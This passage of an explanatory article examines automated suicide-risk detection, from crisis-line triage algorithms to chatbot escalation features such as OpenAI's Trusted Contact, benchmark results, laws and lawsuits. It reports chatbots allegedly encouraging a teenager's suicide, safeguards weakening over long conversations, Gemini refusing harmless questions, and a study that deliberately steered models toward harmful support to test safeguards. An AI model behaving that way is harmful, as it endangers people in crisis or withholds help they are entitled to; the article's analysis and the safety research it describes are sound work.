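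score = log₂(share of conversations with the phrase that are high-risk / share of all conversations that are high-risk)

In an invented example, 10% of all conversations are high-risk, but 60% of those containing "take my life" are. High risk is six times as common in those conversations as it is overall, so the phrase scores log₂(6), or about 2.6. If only 20% of conversations containing "suicide" are high-risk, because many people write about a friend's death, that word scores 1. A phrase can therefore be more informative than an obvious single word.

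Crisis Text Line later replaced this method with a group of neural networks, but word lists remained in use elsewhere. *FAIIR* (2024) describes a youth service that used an algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line, which raised the priority of an opening message if it contained any of 56 English or 73 French words. The system labelled 13% of conversations high-risk and almost all the rest medium-risk, so responders couldn't use the label alone to decide whom to answer first among the rest.

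### What does a wrong ranking cost?

A person the software wrongly ranks low may wait longer than she would with no ranking. Suppose 60 people are waiting, six at high risk, and counsellors can answer one person a minute. If they answer in order of arrival, the average wait is 30.5 minutes.

Suppose the software flags five of the six high-risk people and seven others. Counsellors answer these 12 first, after an average of 6.5 minutes, so the five high-risk people wait 24 minutes less on average. The sixth is among the 48 people the software did not flag, and her average wait rises to 36.5 minutes. If flagged people keep arriving, she could wait much longer.

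False alarms also delay help for people at high risk. Without the seven unnecessary flags, counsellors would have reached the five high-risk people in an average of 3 minutes instead of 6.5. A lower threshold would make the software less likely to miss the sixth person, but it would put more people in the priority group, and the ranking would have no effect if everyone were flagged.

People may also give up while they wait. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* examined calls to the American national crisis line that were routed to centres in Nevada. Between January and November 2025, an average of 11.3% of callers disconnected before anyone answered. This figure covers only phone calls and doesn't show how many callers were at high risk.

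### How well do the rankings work?

Crisis Text Line reported that, in a test on more than 45,000 conversations, its first trained model was 90.2% accurate and had 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the conversations were high-risk. If 10% were, a program that never flagged anyone would have been 90% accurate. The reductions are more informative, and they suggest that the model improved on the word list much more by avoiding false alarms than by finding people the list had missed.

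Crisis Text Line's later post, *Detecting Crisis*, reports that the charity's neural networks identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk and that the charity could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. It describes one texter who had taken an overdose and received a reply within 20 seconds. The post doesn't give a false-alarm rate or report how long the 14% who weren't identified waited. At the time, the software read only the opening messages, so it could easily miss someone who began with "hello" and mentioned suicide later.

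The way the charity labelled its data may also hide mistakes. Counsellors recorded a texter's risk after the conversation, so someone who left the queue before getting a reply had no label. If the software ranked a suicidal person low and she gave up waiting, her case wouldn't count as a miss. Counsellors could also see when the original system had flagged a conversation, which may have led them to ask more about suicide and find more risk in those conversations.

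Stronger evidence of faster responses comes from a service that isn't a crisis line. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes software that searches patients' messages to a large American telehealth provider for signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. It filters messages by keywords, then estimates the risk in those that remain. In a month with 102,471 messages, it detected 98% of the crises, and 66% of its alerts were correct.

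After the provider introduced this system, the typical time before a crisis specialist assessed a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in how staff handled messages. A crisis line that already answers within minutes could save much less time.

A system also needs testing in the language its callers use. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that language models could sort transcripts of Arabic calls into two risk categories, but less severe suicidal thoughts were harder to identify than high risk. Full call transcripts contain more information than the first few messages from someone waiting in a queue, so the result doesn't show that the models could rank people before anyone had talked to them.

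Even a more accurate ranking may not improve the service. *When AI Listens First* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a helpline where callers first talk to an AI, which can pass them to a counsellor. Better risk detection did not necessarily improve results once the model included congestion and callers who gave up. For example, an AI that correctly refers more people to the same number of counsellors could lengthen the queue, and some of those people might leave before they reach a counsellor.

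A crisis line could test for this by first running a new ranking silently and comparing it with counsellors' later judgements. Once the ranking was live, the line could record waiting times for everyone counsellors found to be at high risk, including those the software had missed. It would also need to follow up a sample of people who left before getting a reply and had agreed to be contacted, because the worst ranking mistakes may be among them.

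## What should a chatbot do when its user may be suicidal?

On a crisis line, a counsellor decides what to do about a warning from the software. When someone confides in a chatbot, there may be nobody else in the conversation, so the software has to make the first decision about whether to escalate.

The best-supported course is to ask directly about suicide, keep talking and help the user reach another person, ideally one the user has already chosen. Calling the police or an ambulance without the user's agreement may save someone in immediate danger, but it can also do serious harm, and no study has tested chatbots that do this.

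### When the user's goal is a poor guide

Horvitz's rule starts from the probability that the user wants a particular service. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking about suicide and asks it to keep him company and not to tell anyone. He has stated his goal clearly, but a visit from his sister might protect him better than what he asked for.

A month later he might be grateful if someone had told her, or he might feel betrayed and never mention suicide to anyone again. The chatbot cannot predict which, and asking people afterwards would leave out those who died.

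If the chatbot only followed his request, it would never contact his sister, however dangerous the situation became. But a chatbot designed only to keep users alive might raise an alarm whenever anyone mentioned suicide, including people who have had such thoughts for years and want to talk about them without setting off an emergency.

One solution is to ask users before a crisis what they want. Some psychiatric patients already write advance statements about how they want to be treated if they become very ill. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. She explains in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

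### From listening to calling an ambulance

The least intrusive response is to *keep listening*. This protects the user's privacy and may help them get through a bad night. But hours with a chatbot can replace a call to a friend, and the risk of suicide may grow in the meantime.

The chatbot can *ask directly* whether the user is thinking about suicide. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though many people fear that it could plant the idea. People asked the questions in those studies, so the studies are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Asking can give the chatbot an answer to use instead of a guess, but the user may feel interrogated or lie.

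*Offering a helpline* leaves the choice with the user and does little harm if the chatbot has misjudged the situation. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. But a user who has just described something painful may take a phone number as a sign that the conversation is over, especially if the chatbot repeats it after every message.

The chatbot could instead *pass the conversation to a trained person*, so the user doesn't have to start again with a stranger. That person could notice things the chatbot had missed. This works only if somebody is free to answer, and a user who chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person may leave.

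*Telling a chosen contact* brings in someone who knows the user and may live nearby. But that person may be asleep, may panic, or may be contributing to the user's distress, as an abusive partner might.

*Calling emergency services* is the only one of these moves that can send someone trained to the user's door within minutes. But the company may know only roughly where the user is, and the responders may be armed police. The user could end up in hospital against their will and, in some countries, with a large bill.

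These moves need different thresholds. If a useful helpline offer does 50 times as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the chatbot should make the offer when the chance that it is needed exceeds about 2%. If a necessary police visit does only four times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the threshold is 20%. These ratios are invented, but a company that used one risk score and one threshold for every move would either offer helplines too rarely or send police too often.

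### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature in May 2026 that lets adults arrange an alert in advance. It works in six steps:

1. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off unless they do.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk.
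4. If it flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained staff reviews the case. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
6. If the reviewers find a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

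The user consents at the start and gets a warning before anyone else does. The warning lets them explain a misunderstanding or call the contact themselves, but also gives them a chance to hide what they are feeling. They can withdraw consent at any time by removing the contact, even during the kind of crisis they had prepared for.

Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time. An hour is fast enough if the danger has been building for days, but may be too slow for someone who intends to act immediately. In Scerri and colleagues' terms for transfers of control, OpenAI needs a plan for what ChatGPT does while it waits for the reviewers, and for what happens if the contact never replies. The company says ChatGPT still encourages users to contact hotlines or emergency services when appropriate, but this relies on the person in crisis to make the contact.

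Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but makes the notice harder to act on. The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way, but not whether the user described a passing thought or a plan for tonight. The contact might call the police when calling the user would have been enough, or wait until after work when the user needs help immediately.

#### Changes and results since May

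OpenAI's announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but by June the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, referred only to suicide. The change could reflect a narrower rule or just clearer wording. The page also lists WhatsApp as a way to send notices and says staff will not review a conversation for this feature unless ChatGPT has told the user first.

Trusted Contact can help only people who have switched it on. In September, NPR found that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user during sign-up. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but by then the user may be too upset to choose a contact and wait for them to accept.

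OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. To judge the feature, outsiders would need to know how many notices it had sent, how many were mistaken, how long the reviews took and what the contacts did.

The number of users makes review difficult. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, OpenAI has said that more than a million of its 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts. Spending five minutes on each of a million people would take about 83,000 hours a week, or roughly 2,100 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of those people had a trusted contact, 21 reviewers would be enough. Not every mention would need review, but a small team that can meet a one-hour target now could struggle to do so if the feature grew popular.

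#### Does choosing a contact save lives?

The most relevant evidence comes from an American trial that predates ChatGPT. Teenagers in hospital for suicide risk named adults they trusted. Staff taught those adults about the teenagers' treatment and warning signs, then phoned them every week for three months. King and colleagues reported in 2019 that, 11 to 14 years after the trial, two of the 223 teenagers with nominated adults had died, compared with 13 of the 225 who had received only usual care.

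That difference is striking, but it rests on 15 deaths from all causes, and the researchers had not originally designed the trial to study mortality. The adults also received far more help than a ChatGPT contact, who gets a notice and a link to guidance. OpenAI says on its help page that contacts are not expected to act as counsellors or crisis responders. This is fair to them, but it is unclear how much a single untrained person can help.

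Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be unwilling to name anyone as a contact. She doubts that a chatbot can replace a trained professional in helping a patient choose contacts, but she sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

### Alerts to parents and other companies' practice

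Trusted Contact extended a system that OpenAI had introduced for teenagers in September 2025. Under that system, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can receive an alert if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress. The main difference is that adults choose who receives the alert and can pick a friend instead of a relative, whereas a teenager's alert goes to a parent.

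Most parents would want to know that their child may be suicidal, and many could act at once by sitting with the child or arranging care. But an alert could put a teenager at risk if the distress comes from abuse at home or the parent would punish them for what they discussed. A reviewer who sees signs of either needs another adult or service to contact. Linked accounts also don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the feature or who uses a separate account.

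Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that in February 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Repeated searches are easier to detect than a change of mood over a long chat, but some teenagers make them because they are worried about a friend or doing homework.

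Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its chatbot, Claude, displays a banner with helplines when a classifier detects possible risk, and the user decides whether to contact one. Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, instead stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. This prevents harmful replies on its own service, but some of those teenagers will have moved to other chatbots.

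### Do chatbots recognise the danger?

Chatbots handle clear statements better than ambiguous ones. In 2025 McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and put each one 100 times to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Gemini (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Thirteen clinicians sorted the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group. In the next-highest group, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

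Gemini's low figure is not necessarily the best, because Gemini also often declined to answer harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. A refusal can discourage someone who is looking for help. The test used only single questions, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would notice a user becoming more desperate.

Chatbots can fail suicidal users in ways that are hard to predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, described earlier for its triage errors, also included patients with suicidal thoughts. The service's crisis message appeared less reliably when a patient mentioned a specific method than when the patient mentioned none, even though clinicians generally treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger.

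In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so some of the replies still counted as errors may be ones on which experts disagree.

### Why long conversations are harder

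A small error rate can add up. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 is about 63%. Real mistakes are not independent, because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, and one bad reply can make the next more likely.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer models stayed above 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

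The figures Anthropic published in December 2025 show how much a test's length can matter. The table gives the share of appropriate responses to users at risk.

| Model | Single message | Several turns | Taking over an older, troubling conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

On single messages, the three models look almost equally good. Over several turns, Opus 4.1 failed about three times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic made the longer tests difficult on purpose, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the companies used different conversations and standards. Newer models have since replaced all three.

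In November 2025, the charity Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in which testers posed as teenagers. The chatbots often responded well to explicit statements of risk but missed warning signs scattered through longer, more natural conversations.

Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a harmful chatbot for months, so some build one and test it on written cases. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) changed the internal calculations of three small open models to strengthen eight habits of bad emotional support. They tested the altered models on 112 conversations of 20 turns each, 26 of them about suicidal thoughts. These models gave consistently more harmful responses than the originals, and specially written safety instructions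 reduced the harm.

The experiment is more useful for testing safeguards than for estimating how often real chatbots behave badly, because Chia and colleagues deliberately made the models do so. Each "conversation" was also one person's message cut into sentences, so the person never reacted to what the chatbot had just written. That reaction may be what makes a long chat dangerous, for example when a chatbot agrees with a hopeless thought and the user becomes more certain of it. GPT-4o scored the replies, and it may miss some of the same problems as the tested models.

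### What do false alarms and missed cases cost?

If a chatbot fails to recognize that a user is suicidal, the result can be a death that someone might have prevented. The user may also confide in the chatbot for weeks while the people around them know nothing. Detection would not always save the user, since the person notified may hear too late or not know what to do.

False alarms will be common for any alert about immediate danger, because few people who mention suicide are about to act. An unnecessary helpline offer is a small annoyance, but mistakenly notifying one of the user's contacts reveals something private and can't be undone. After two or three mistaken notices, the contact may also start to ignore them.

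Users may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they fear triggering an alert. This is hard to measure because the company would record fewer conversations about suicide and might conclude that its users are safer.

An unwanted police visit can do much more damage. It can frighten or humiliate the person in front of family and neighbours, and police have killed people during welfare checks. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. But on its help page for Trusted Contact, OpenAI reserves the right to share information related to the feature with authorities when the law requires it or when necessary to protect someone's safety. Users need a clearer explanation of whether a conversation could lead to a police visit.

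### Does intervening without consent help?

The case for overriding a user's wishes is that suicidal crises often pass, while death is permanent. During a crisis, a person may be unable to weigh their future properly. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, so keeping someone safe for a few hours can give them many more years of life.

There is less evidence that forced care achieves this. In a study of 196,610 American veterans who sought care for suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, Ross and colleagues (2023) found that about 12% attempted suicide within a year whether or not the hospital admitted them. Among those who had made an attempt within the past day, admission was associated with a lower risk, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. They estimated that admission reduced the risk for 28% of all patients and increased it for 24%.

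The study was observational, and many of the admissions were voluntary. It still suggests that hospital care helps some people and harms others, so it would be a poor rule to send everyone who mentions suicide to hospital.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary admission in one Pennsylvania county. Some evaluating doctors were much more willing than others to keep patients in hospital, and patients could not choose their doctor. This let the researchers compare similar people who received different decisions. In borderline cases, admission nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. One likely reason is that people can lose their jobs or housing because of a hospital stay.

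Those results apply to people doctors might disagree about, not to someone in obvious, immediate danger. But a chatbot's alerts would include many borderline cases, and the company would know less about each person than a doctor who had examined them.

The 988 crisis line's policy is to use the least invasive option that will keep the caller safe, and to send help without consent only when the danger is immediate and the caller won't cooperate. The line reports that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. A chatbot company could follow the same policy, but it should have a trained person talk to the user before sending anyone. A counsellor can ask whether the user is safe and often agree on a plan with them, which a reviewer who only reads the transcript can't do.

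### What California and New York require

Two American states have laws on *companion chatbots*, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over time. Both require the company to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. The plan must include referring them to a crisis service.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It also requires the company to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

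Since 1 January 2026, California's law has required any company that operates a companion chatbot to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish the details on its website. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

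From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This figure will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that the software detects risk well, that it displays the helpline too readily or that many of its users are in distress. The figure also won't show how many people contacted the service they were referred to or got an answer.

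Neither law requires a company to notify a relative, have a person review the conversation or call emergency services. A company can therefore comply by having its chatbot offer a helpline, and features such as Trusted Contact go beyond the legal minimum. It is debatable whether a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion. California's definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which could include ChatGPT, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

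### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, alleged that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide and encouraged him. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death, argues that Adam broke its terms of use, and claims that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer responds that Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

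In February 2026 a California court ordered 12 ChatGPT product liability cases to be coordinated under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of them. Five of these concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and four alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law against deliberately encouraging or assisting suicide. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

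One of the newer cases concerns whether the software should have alerted someone. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities before he died 23 days later. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI could have flagged the conversation. Thubron reports that, after the Raine suit, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. If the Habibs' account is accurate, that safeguard failed, but no court has yet ruled on their claims.

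State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products are safe. The suits cite failures to discourage suicide among many other alleged harms, and accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state could win on the safety claims by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

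#### What have the courts decided?

The rulings so far have mostly been about procedure. The coordination order put the cases before one judge, and in August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. Neither was a finding on whether the allegations are true.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. Product liability law can make a company liable for a defective design even if the company wasn't careless, but it generally doesn't cover services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The families point to design choices, such as making the chatbot agreeable and emotionally warm. OpenAI may also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects ChatGPT's replies.

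The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. The National Law Review reports that she treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still unsettled whether a chatbot is one. Both accounts have some basis, because she treated it as a product only for claims about the app's design and only in deciding whether the case could go ahead. The parties settled before any court decided whether the design had caused the death.

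Even if the families establish that ChatGPT is a product, they will still have to prove that its design contributed to each death. The Habibs' complaint about the missing warning also raises the question of whether a company that can detect danger has a duty to tell someone. California's chatbot law requires only a referral to a crisis service, so the Habibs would probably have to base that duty on general negligence law.
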